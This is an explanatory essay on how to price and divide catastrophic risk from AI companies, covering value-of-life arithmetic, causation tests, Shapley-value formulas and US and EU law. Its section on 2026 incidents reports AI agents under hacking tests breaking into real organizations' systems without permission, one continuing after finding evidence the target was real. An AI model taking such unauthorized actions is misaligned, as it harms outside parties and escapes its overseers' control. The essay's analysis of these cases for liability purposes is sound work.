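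A charge on AI companies would use the $100,000 rather than these spending shares, because the $100,000 measures the harm the risk does to each person. That harm is the same whether or not anyone knows how to prevent it.

Jones's baseline gives no value to future generations. If ten future people would have lived for every person alive today and their lives counted equally, the loss from extinction would be eleven times as large. His model includes a term for future people, but he notes that choosing its size raises difficult philosophical questions. His calculation also leaves out non-fatal harms, such as a permanent loss of human control over the future.

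It also leaves out most of the benefits of AI, because he assumes companies will develop the technology and asks only how much to spend on safety. In an earlier paper, he considered whether to develop AI at all and found that people might reasonably accept fairly large risks if it also cured diseases and lengthened lives.

The value of a statistical life works best for small risks. At a 25% risk, the same multiplication gives $2.5 million per person, far more than most people could pay. Some people would not accept a one-in-four chance of death for any sum, so no price could represent their consent.

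### The price of a company-year

Jones does not calculate a charge for individual companies, but his figures allow a rough one. The following is arithmetic, with a 1% risk over 20 years, 340 million Americans and five frontier companies that share the cost equally:

$100,000 × 340 million people = $34 trillion

$34 trillion ÷ 20 years = $1.7 trillion a year

$1.7 trillion ÷ 5 companies = **$340 billion per company-year**

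The yearly total is about 6% of American output. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that a stock market listing could value Anthropic, one of the frontier companies, at $2 trillion. If the total were divided equally, Anthropic's charge of $340 billion a year would add up to that value in about six years. Equal division is the simplest method, but there are others.

A commenter on an online forum reached a much lower figure by starting from the superforecasters' 0.38%. He valued the world at twenty years of its economic output, about $2,000 trillion, and spread the expected loss over the 77 years to 2100. That gives about $100 billion a year for the whole industry, or $20 billion a year for each of five companies.

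The two industry totals differ by a factor of 17, mostly because the yearly probability is 0.05% in the first calculation and about 0.005% in the second. The values placed on what might be lost are much closer. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, which is 1.7 times the commenter's figure for the entire world economy.

The next table starts from $340 billion and changes one assumption at a time.

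| Change to the calculation | Price per company-year |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.38% instead of 1% | $129 billion |
| Risk of 10%, the researchers' median | $3.4 trillion |
| Risk of 25%, the top of the researchers' middle half | $8.5 trillion |
| 77 years instead of 20 | $88 billion |
| $5 million per life instead of $10 million | $170 billion |
| Ten companies instead of five | $170 billion |
| All 8.3 billion people instead of Americans only | $8.3 trillion |

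The rows based on the researchers' answers assume that the whole risk falls within 20 years and that everyone would die, neither of which the survey question specified.

The price depends most on the probability of a catastrophe and the number of people counted. A legislature could decide whose deaths a company must pay for and how much weight to give future generations, but it can't decide the probability by a vote. Giving weight to future generations might raise the price without any obvious limit. If the risk were 1 in a million over 20 years, the price would be $34 million per company-year, which a large company could easily pay.

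The 2026 panel's answers show how much the price could change within a few years. Suppose that exactly 10% of Americans would die in the catastrophe the panel considered, and that the risk up to 2030 is spread over five years. The median expert's estimate of 0.08% under slow progress then gives a price of about $11 billion per company-year, and the estimate of 1% under rapid progress gives $136 billion. A regulator would have to choose between these prices before knowing how fast AI will advance.

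### What makes AI companies different from pathogen laboratories

In a pathogen laboratory, the danger of a given kind of work changes little from year to year, so old accident records remain useful. An AI company regularly replaces its models with more capable ones. If one model could not help a terrorist, its successor may still be able to, so a clean record with the first is weak evidence about the second.

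AI companies also share methods, because they read the same research and hire one another's staff. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, had previously worked at OpenAI. If several companies rely on the same safety technique, it may fail for all of them at once.

Because of such *correlated failures*, the industry's risk can't be calculated from each company's risk alone, even if a regulator knows those risks exactly. Suppose that each of five companies has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over 20 years. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe is 4.9%. If the failures depend entirely on a shared method that works for everyone or for no one, the chance is 1%.

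Correlation also makes a safe record less informative. If five companies operate for ten years without a catastrophe and their risks are independent, they provide 50 company-years of evidence. By the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used for viral infections, the upper limit on the risk is 3 ÷ 50, or 6% a year. If all five would fail together, the same record provides only ten years of evidence, and the limit is 3 ÷ 10, or 30% a year.

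The harm may come long after the work that made it possible. Users may find a dangerous application that the company never tested. Someone may copy the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, and run it without the company's safeguards. The company can't recall a copied model, so a charge for the year of training would need to cover misuse many years later. The closest parallel in the pathogen debate is a published method for making a virus.

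Each model also builds on years of research by other people. A company that trains the first model capable of causing a catastrophe may have added only a small improvement to published methods. Assigning the whole risk to that company would imply that the earlier research contributed nothing to it.

### Which unit fits best?

The company-year is a convenient unit for dividing an industry-wide estimate, but like the laboratory-year, it ignores size. If two of the five companies merged, each of the remaining four would be assigned a quarter of the risk instead of a fifth, even if the same people kept building the same models.

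A charge per training run would track the creation of new dangers more closely, but not the dangers that come from using the models. It would also need to exempt runs below a minimum size, because companies do many small experimental runs that pose almost no risk.

Computing power is easier to measure and add up. A company that used ten times as much would pay ten times as much, and splitting one large run into several smaller ones would not reduce the bill. But as methods improve, the same amount of computing produces a more capable model. A company would also get no discount for precautions such as better protection against theft, because they do not change how much computing it has used.

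Charging for each released model would work for harm caused by users, but it would exempt models that a company doesn't release. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos model, and some forecasters took this as evidence that AI had already reached a dangerous level of capability. A withheld model could still be stolen or cause harm inside the company.

The best unit is probably the *model-year*, one sufficiently capable model that exists for one year, whether or not the public can use it. The rate could depend on the model's capabilities, how many people have access to it and how well the company protects its weights. Each training run would need a separate charge for dangers that arise during training. But the surveys and panels estimate the risk from AI as a whole, so a regulator would still need evidence about individual models to set these rates.

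### Ratings in words or estimates in numbers?

Frontier companies' safety reports mostly rate danger in words. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, into levels called "High" and "Critical", which describe what a model could do rather than how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic has said there is a very low, but not negligible, risk that its models might act against human interests and contribute to a catastrophe. No frontier company appears to publish a probability that its own work will lead to a catastrophe.

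The public figures are mostly personal opinions. According to Axios, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Neither figure is an estimate of Anthropic's own contribution to the risk. Hubinger's figure covers everything the industry might build over ten years, so it can also be consistent with a very low risk rating for an existing model.

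At $10 million per life, a 10% chance of extinction over ten years would cost $34 trillion a year in American deaths alone. That is more than the country's annual output, so a charge based on Hubinger's figure would amount to a ban.

The main argument for requiring numbers is that a word such as "low" can describe risks that differ a thousandfold. One person might call a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 low, and another might use the word for 1 in a million. With 340 million lives at stake, the first risk has an expected cost of $3.4 trillion a year and the second $3.4 billion. Numbers would also let the public compare AI with other technologies. Axios observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of disaster from an aircraft, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

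Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. If one company estimated its yearly risk at 3 in 1,000 and another at 3 in a million, both would most likely have clean records after ten years, and those records would not show which estimate was right. A precise figure might then give a guess more authority than it deserves.

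Companies might also have reasons to avoid giving an honest number. A company that admitted to a 3% risk could lose customers to a rival that denied any danger. A rule that applied to every company would reduce this disadvantage. Anthropic's possible $2 trillion valuation suggests that investors have tolerated Amodei's remarks, though they might react differently to a figure in an official company report.

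If companies were charged according to their estimated risk, every company would want a low estimate. Fouchier's estimate for his own laboratory was millions of times lower than his critics' estimate for similar work, so a regulator would be unwise to let companies calculate their own final figures. It could instead require them to publish rates that outsiders can check, such as how often testers get past a model's safeguards or how often practice attempts to steal its weights succeed. Independent assessors could use those rates in scenarios and publish a range for the risk of catastrophe, with the assumptions behind each end of it.

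## Which party causes a catastrophe when several contribute?

A regulator that assigns part of a shared risk to one company needs a rule for deciding when a company has caused a harm to which others contributed. Lawyers have several such rules, and computer scientists have added one that gives a number.

An invented case shows the differences. An attacker wants to cut off a region's electricity and asks company A's AI model for a plan. The plan depends on a software weakness that university researchers described in a published paper. The attacker carries it out with an automation tool sold by firm B, and 200 people die in the blackout.

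### The but-for test

Lawyers usually begin with the *but-for test*, under which an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If the attacker needed the plan, the paper and the tool, then A, the researchers and B are all causes, along with the attacker. The test does not rank them, and it also counts remote causes, such as the attacker's parents having had a child. Courts narrow the list by adding requirements, such as that the party could have foreseen the harm.

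The but-for test fails under *overdetermination*, when more than one cause would have been enough. Suppose the attacker also asks the model of a rival, company C. Both models produce complete plans, and the attacker follows the steps they have in common. Removing either plan alone would not have prevented the attack, so neither company is a but-for cause, although there would have been no attack if both models had refused.

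The same thing happens if the attacker asks only A's model but would have turned to C's if A's had refused. A can truthfully say that its model made no difference. When several models are equally capable, any company whose model an attacker chooses can say this.

### The NESS test and material contribution

In the 1980s the American legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test that handles both situations. Under this test, usually called NESS, a condition is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. This means that some set of the conditions actually present was enough to bring about the harm, but would not have been enough without that condition.

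If the attacker gets plans from both A's model and C's model, each plan is a cause. The attacker, A's plan, the paper and B's tool make up a sufficient set, and the set is no longer sufficient without A's plan. The same is true of C's plan in the set where it replaces A's. If the attacker asks only A's model, A's plan is still a cause, but C is not, because its model produced nothing.

But NESS doesn't measure degrees of causation, so a company whose model supplied one small but necessary detail is as much a cause as a company whose model wrote the whole plan. Some courts instead ask whether a party made a *material contribution*, meaning one that was more than trivial. In the British case *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a worker had fallen ill after inhaling silica dust from two sources at work, and his employer was at fault for only one of them. Nobody could show that he would have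 stayed healthy without the dust from that source. The House of Lords held the employer liable anyway, because that dust had materially contributed to his disease.

The idea of material contribution works best for harms that grow with each contribution. A's contribution was probably material if its plan turned a one-hour blackout into a three-day one, and probably not if the model only tidied up a plan the attacker had already written. There is no agreed measure for cases between these extremes.

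### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a number in place of the yes-or-no answer:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on the cause. A party that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

Their main example is a vote. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote makes a difference. If five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. So *k* is 5, and each of the eleven voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 victory, *k* is 0 and each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. In a 1001–0 victory, each voter has a degree of 1/501.

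In the version of the attack with two complete plans, A's plan becomes decisive after one change, removing C's plan, so A and C each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The attacker, the paper and B's tool each have a degree of 1, because the attack needed all of them. If C's model was only a reserve that the attacker never used, A still has 1/2 but C has 0. Chockler and Halpern reach the same figures in an example where Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it and Billy's would have done so a moment later, so Suzy has 1/2 and Billy has 0.

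The table applies the four tests to company A in several versions of the case.

| What happened | But-for | NESS | Material contribution | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's model could have produced the plan | Cause | Cause | Probably | 1 |
| The attacker would have used C's model if A's had refused | Not a cause | Cause | Probably | 1/2 |
| A's and C's models both produced complete plans, and the attacker used both | Not a cause | Cause | Probably | 1/2 |
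| Five companies' models did so | Not a cause | Cause | Arguable | 1/5 |
| A's model repeated instructions that the attacker also took from the paper | Not a cause | Cause | Probably not | 1/2 |

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) cites evidence that the degree of responsibility qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. The degree can also be higher for a larger contributor. In one example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a voter who controls a block of eight votes has a degree of 1, and a voter who would matter only if that block were split has a degree of 1/2.

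A regulator could not use these numbers to divide a bill, because they do not add up to 1. The degrees of the eleven voters in the 11–0 victory add up to 11/6, and those of the six winners in the 6–5 vote add up to 6. A company's degree also falls as more rivals offer the same dangerous help, from 1/2 with one rival to 1/5 with four, even though the victims are no safer.

The result can also depend on how an analyst describes the case. Suppose the attacker used A's plan and four rival models were also available. If the analyst lists each rival model separately, four facts have to change and A's degree is 1/5. A's degree rises to 1/2 if the analyst lists the attacker's willingness to try another model as a single fact, because only that fact has to change. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that the right choice of variables may not be obvious. If the description of the rock-throwing leaves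 out whose rock arrived first, Billy also becomes a cause.

The definition omits intentions by design, so the attacker and the maker of an ordinary automation tool can both have a degree of 1. Anyone who wants to treat them differently has to do so on other grounds.

One of those grounds is what each party knew. Chockler and Halpern define *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected before it acted, given what it knew or ought to have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and none of them knows which single rifle holds live bullets. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. If an attacker were equally likely to choose any of ten companies' models, and the chosen model were essential to the attack, each company would likewise have a degree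 of blame of 1/10 for releasing its model. A charge set in advance resembles blame in this sense, while a lawsuit after the event is closer to responsibility.

### What companies said about fault in 2026

In 2026, several companies' models entered outside organizations' computer systems without permission while the companies or their contractors were testing the models' hacking skills. The statements that followed are the best evidence so far of how the parties would argue about a larger harm.

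In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible. It had been testing them with some safeguards deliberately left off, and it described them as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution.

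OpenAI's longer account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reported that an internal team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorized activity in late May, but that its significance was not apparent to the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI also wrote of AI agents taking dangerous actions "that no human directed".

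Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source.

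None of the four tests of causation depends on malice, though it would matter to a prosecutor. OpenAI's decision to test with weaker safeguards probably passes the but-for test, and its failure to act on what the internal team saw in May may pass too. The agents' own behaviour also passes, but an agent cannot pay damages. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points to aviation, where regulators treat automation as a tool and hold people accountable for it. On that approach, saying that "no human directed" the actions describes the danger but does not provide a defence.

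Most of the other cases involved Irregular, a contractor that builds simulated networks where AI companies test their models. Some of these networks should have been isolated but were connected to the internet.

Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Anthropic's models had gained access to the systems of three organizations. The company attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It also said publicly that "many factors contributed" and, as CyberScoop reports, appealed to a "blameless postmortem culture", in which engineers look for causes without punishing individuals.

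Meta was more specific, blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular in a statement quoted by Pardesi and Dey (2026) in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Meta learned of the intrusion from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. OpenAI disclosed two cases on 4 August, one involving Irregular and the other from tests by the British government's AI Security Institute.

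Google's disclosure came last. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had notified Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July and regarded all their cases as a single issue.

Irregular had already told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's and involved no sophisticated hacking. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that the firm declined to say whether other clients were affected, citing its continuing investigation. Irregular published its findings on 14 August. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the firm of using ambiguous language that made several intrusions sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026).

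The organizations whose systems the models entered have said much less in public. Pardesi and Dey could describe the company in Meta's case only as unidentified, and none of the organizations in Anthropic's cases appears to have said publicly who was at fault.

The developers are still responsible despite Irregular's mistake. The harm required both the open connection and the model's use of it, so each was a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. The Blaze reports that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the model found evidence in all four runs that the target was real, and continued each time. Even with the contractor's mistake, a developer could have trained the model to stop at that point.

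Whether to count one issue or several depends on what a regulator is estimating. If it is estimating how often test environments fail, it should count a shared mistake by one contractor once, because the four companies' failures were correlated. If it is estimating how often models attack real systems when they get the chance, it should count every case separately, which would give Anthropic alone at least three.

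The incidents also change what companies ought to know. In a note to clients, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed. A company that left a test network open in January would bear less blame, in Chockler and Halpern's sense, than one that did the same in September.

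### Where current laws draw the line

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large AI developers to assess *catastrophic risk*. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that their work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

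The invented blackout would probably fall outside this definition despite its 200 deaths, because a human attacker directed it and the law covers help with planning only for the four kinds of weapon. The definition would apply if A's model had run the whole cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

If the attacker had instead wanted help with a biological weapon, A might rely on an exclusion in California's law. The law does not count information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A could therefore use the exclusion if the university paper contained much the same instructions, but not on the ground that C's model would have supplied them.

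SB 53 also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. The exclusion therefore does not apply merely because an attack ran through another firm's product. The law does not define a material contribution, so a regulator or court would have to decide how much a model must contribute.

The definition determines what a company must assess and report, not who compensates victims. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish the required documents, report an incident or follow its own safety framework. Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty.

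New York's RAISE Act will use the same definition and exclusions when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original version was narrower, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced this with material contribution, which is easier to satisfy because an act can contribute to a harm without making it probable. The bill also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation will cost a developer at most $1 million, and a later one at most $3 million.

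The amended Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. Meta's statement about Irregular is one such argument. The Act gives victims no right to sue for violations, so the argument would matter mainly in cases brought by the state or under other laws.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. Kierans and colleagues explain that the strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and that the law presumes a model is powerful enough for this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties depend on what the model can do and apply even if nobody has misused it.

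Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, another firm that modifies the model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁵. The modifying firm's duties as a provider cover only the modification.

This rule is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of training added instead of the danger. A firm that removed a model's safeguards with a little extra training would stay far below the threshold, even if its change made the attack possible. The rule also does not settle who pays after a disaster. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU had planned a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in early 2025.

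They would prefer the rule for nuclear power, under which an operator remains liable for harm done by other people if its security was inadequate. Under that rule, a company with inadequate security could not escape liability by blaming a thief who stole and misused its model. A legislature could also avoid much of the argument about causes by naming in advance who must pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that such a rule would work well with compulsory insurance.

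### Tracing a harm to one model

Nobody can apply these rules without knowing which model the attacker used. Investigators of an escaped virus have an advantage, because they can sequence its genome and compare it with the strains that laboratories hold. A close match to an unusual laboratory strain, such as one carrying the mutations from the ferret experiments, would be strong evidence that the virus came from a laboratory working with that strain.

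Investigators may be able to use a virus's genome to trace it to a site, but not to the party at fault. The virus in Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak matched a strain used at the Pirbright site, where both a research institute and a vaccine manufacturer worked with it.

Misuse of a published method is harder to trace. If someone uses a paper to rebuild a virus, the virus's genome may show which strain they copied, but not who copied it or which paper they read. A harmful act planned with an AI model can also be hard to trace, since the plan may carry no mark of the model that produced it.

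The Hugging Face intrusion shows that a victim may be unable to identify the model involved on its own. The company could work out what happened from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. But its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said it did not know which model was involved, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an *open-weight* one, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI identified the model. Its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected the alert to Hugging Face a day later.

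The best evidence is therefore likely to be the developer's own records of what its model received and produced. If their times and contents match the victim's log, they can show which model and version was involved, which account used it, and what each model did if there were several. OpenAI concluded that an internal research model had driven most of the intrusion, but that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, had also copied some private data.

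The company that holds these records may be the one that would have to pay, and even an honest search can miss things, as Anthropic's did. An outside investigator would need the right to preserve and inspect the records. Pardesi and Dey report that a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep all documents that might be relevant to the Hugging Face breach. But a request made after the event cannot bring back records that a company has already deleted.

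The developer of an open-weight model may have no records of how an attacker used it, because the attacker runs it on a private computer. Investigators would have to find that computer and recover the model or the saved conversations from it. If the model were a modified copy, they could compare its weights with those of published models to identify the original. They would still have to work out whether the dangerous ability came from the original or the modification.

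Even with proof that an attacker used A's model, investigators would also need to know what the attacker could have done without it to show that the model made a material contribution. They could put the same questions to the model again, and to the rival models and search engines available at the time, and ask experts which answers would have helped. The test would be fair only if they could still run the exact version the attacker had used, which would be impossible if the company routinely deleted its old models. Such a test may still be possible for the July intrusion, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research model afterward instead of deleting it.

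## By what formula can a shared risk be divided?

A regulator that charges companies before any disaster happens needs a formula to divide the estimated risk they create together into a figure for each company. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility are unsuitable because they can add up to more or less than 100%.

The simplest rule divides the total equally among the companies. A proportional rule divides it according to something the regulator can measure, such as the computing power each company uses. The shares always add up to the total under both rules, and the regulator can calculate them without knowing how dangerous any one company is.

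A third rule assigns each company its marginal risk, which is the total risk with all the companies operating minus the total without that company. The examples below assume that the other companies carry on as before when one leaves, but even then these amounts may not add up to the total risk.

The fourth rule is the Shapley value, named after the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Imagine that the companies start work one at a time. Each adds something to the risk when it starts, and the amount may depend on who is already there. A company's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every possible order:

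Shapley value of company *i* = sum over all groups *S* without *i* of [*s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of companies, *s* is the number in group *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the risk if only the companies in *S* were at work. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the companies in *S* start before *i*. With three companies, this fraction is 1/3 when *i* starts first, 1/3 when *i* starts last, and 1/6 for each of the two groups *S* that contain a single company.

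*Shapley values* (2019), an essay in favour of the method, lists the four properties that lead to this formula. The shares add up to the total risk. Companies that contribute equally get equal shares, and a company that adds no risk to any combination of companies gets no share. If the risk has two separate parts, such as accidents and misuse, dividing each part and adding the results gives the same shares as dividing the whole. No other formula has all four properties. An equal split has all but the third, since a harmless company would get the same share as a dangerous one.

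### Accidents that add up

Suppose that companies A, B and C have independent chances of 10%, 5% and 1% of causing a catastrophic accident. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99, or 15.355%. The table shows how many percentage points each company contributes to that total, for each order in which the companies can be added.

| Order of starting | A adds | B adds | C adds |
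|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 4.5 | 0.855 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 4.455 | 0.9 |
| B, A, C | 9.5 | 5 | 0.855 |
| B, C, A | 9.405 | 5 | 0.95 |
| C, A, B | 9.9 | 4.455 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 9.405 | 4.95 | 1 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **9.70** | **4.73** | **0.93** |

The next table compares the rules. For the proportional rule, it assumes that A uses 20% of the three companies' computing power, B 50% and C 30%.

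| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5.12 | 5.12 | 5.12 | 15.355 |
| In proportion to computing power | 3.07 | 7.68 | 4.61 | 15.355 |
| Marginal risk | 9.405 | 4.455 | 0.855 | 14.715 |
| Shapley value | 9.70 | 4.73 | 0.93 | 15.355 |

Marginal risks and Shapley values nearly agree, and both are close to each company's own accident risk. Dividing by head count or computing power gives shares that are far off, because neither has much to do with accident risk in this example. If the regulator knew the accident risks, it could divide the total in proportion to them, giving shares of 9.60, 4.80 and 0.96.

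The marginal risks leave 0.64 points unassigned, which is the chance that two or more companies have an accident. A's marginal risk covers only the cases in which A has an accident and the others don't, because in all other cases removing A would change nothing. The Shapley value also counts the cases with several accidents and divides each equally among the companies that had an accident.

The choice between equal and proportional division comes up again if a company cannot pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of how mock jurors reassign the fault they had given to an AI system, notes that American law usually divides an insolvent party's share in proportion to the others' fault. If A went bankrupt, this rule would raise C's share from 0.93 to 2.52 points. Splitting A's share equally between B and C would raise C's share to 5.78 points, nearly six times C's own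 accident risk.

### When any one company would be enough

The rules produce very different results in an example a commenter posted in a 2026 online discussion of marginal risk. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to build one determines the outcome. There is a 90% chance that its system is unsafe, and if it is safe, it prevents the others from doing harm later.

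Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of success, and there is a 90% chance of catastrophe if at least one succeeds. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 99.2%, or 89.28%. With two developers it would be 86.4%, and with one it would be 72%. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore only 2.88 percentage points. The three marginal risks add up to 8.64 points, which leaves about 90% of the total risk unassigned.

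The first developer to start always adds 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88. Each developer is equally likely to be in each position, so each has a Shapley value of (72 + 14.4 + 2.88) ÷ 3, or 29.76 points. This is also the equal share, because the developers are identical.

Both examples use the same arithmetic, but they differ in how often more than one company would have caused the catastrophe. In the first, two or more accidents happen 0.64% of the time, so the total risk is close to the sum of the separate risks. In the second, at least two developers would have succeeded 89.6% of the time, so the catastrophe would usually have happened even if one of them had not taken part. A discovery that several companies are close to making has the structure of the second example, while the theft of one company's model is more like the first.

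The commenter was replying to an argument that, with three to ten developers, one developer's marginal risk should be a third to a tenth of the total. In the commenter's example, it is one thirty-first of the total. The commenter admitted the example was oversimplified, and its probabilities are invented. But any high chance that a rival would do the same makes marginal risks small, however large the total.

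### Failures with a shared cause

Correlated failures also change the shares. The table uses the same five companies, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over 20 years. In the middle row, half of each company's risk comes from a shared safety technique failing for all five at once.

| How the failures are related | Total risk | Marginal risk of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
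| Independent | 4.90% | 0.96 points | 0.98 points |
| Half of each company's risk is shared | 2.97% | 0.49 points | 0.59 points |
| All of it is shared | 1% | 0 | 0.2 points |

The companies are equally dangerous in every row. As their failures become more correlated, the total risk and each company's Shapley value fall, while its marginal risk falls to zero.

A charge based on either marginal risk or the Shapley value would discourage companies from trying different approaches to safety, even if the industry might learn from them. Suppose that in the last row one company replaces the shared technique with its own, which is just as likely to fail but fails independently. The company's risk is still 1%, but its Shapley value rises from 0.2 to 0.99 percentage points because there are now two separate ways for a catastrophe to happen.

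### Who counts as a party?

Frontier AI companies depend on chip makers, investors and governments, and much of the harm may come through their users. Adding any of these to the calculation changes everyone's Shapley value. The next table adds parties to the three-developer example. The total is 89.28 points in every row.

| Parties in the calculation | Each developer | Each other party |
|---|---|---|
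| Three developers | 29.76 | |
| Three developers and the only chip maker | 9.12 | 61.92 |
| Three developers and two chip makers, either of which could supply everyone | 13.82 | 23.90 |
| Three developers, the only chip maker and a government whose permission they all need | 4.42 | 38.02 |

The only chip maker gets the largest share because no developer can build anything without it, while the developers can replace one another. An investor's share would likewise be large if every developer needed its money and small if many others were willing to pay. *Shapley values* gives a milder example from employment. If an organization creates a job worth 100 units and three equally good people apply, the organization's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33.

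Splitting one party into several has a similar effect. In another of the essay's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government counts as one party, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary, the charity's value drops to about 45,000 for the same work.

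A law or a regulator has to decide who belongs on the list of parties that share the risk, because the formula cannot. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a record that links each component of an AI system to the party responsible for it. After a harm, investigators would estimate how much each component contributed and add up the contributions for each party. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American program for cleaning up polluted sites. Each contributor would be liable for its share unless it could show otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the companies that hold the evidence. Neither proposal specifies how far up the supply chain the list should extend. A chip maker supplies something every model needs, but it also supplies weather forecasters and hospitals, and it may be unable to tell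 what a customer will build.

### The argument among effective altruists

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time, have debated the same rules as ways of assigning credit. Their usual measure, *counterfactual impact*, is the same calculation as marginal risk, applied to benefits. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote that people should compare the results of their actions with "what would have happened anyway". The essay argues that this reasoning, as altruists practise it, makes them less cooperative.

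*Shapley values* describes cases where counterfactual impacts add up to strange totals. In one, Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so neither had any counterfactual impact, while the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. In another, ten people each copy and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release causes the full 10 million units of damage. Each person's counterfactual harm is zero, but their Shapley value is 1 million units of harm.

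Counterfactual impacts can also add up to more than the total good done. Alice and Bob each have $1,000, and a joint project worth 15 units needs both donations. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15, so their impacts sum to 30. If they instead funded separate projects worth 10 units each, they would do 20 units of good, but each would have a counterfactual impact of only 10. The essay argues that they should maximize their Shapley values instead. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both would choose the separate projects.

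But if only Alice follows this advice and leaves the joint project, Bob's $1,000 achieves nothing and the total falls from 15 to 10. The Shapley value leads to the better outcome only if Bob switches too.

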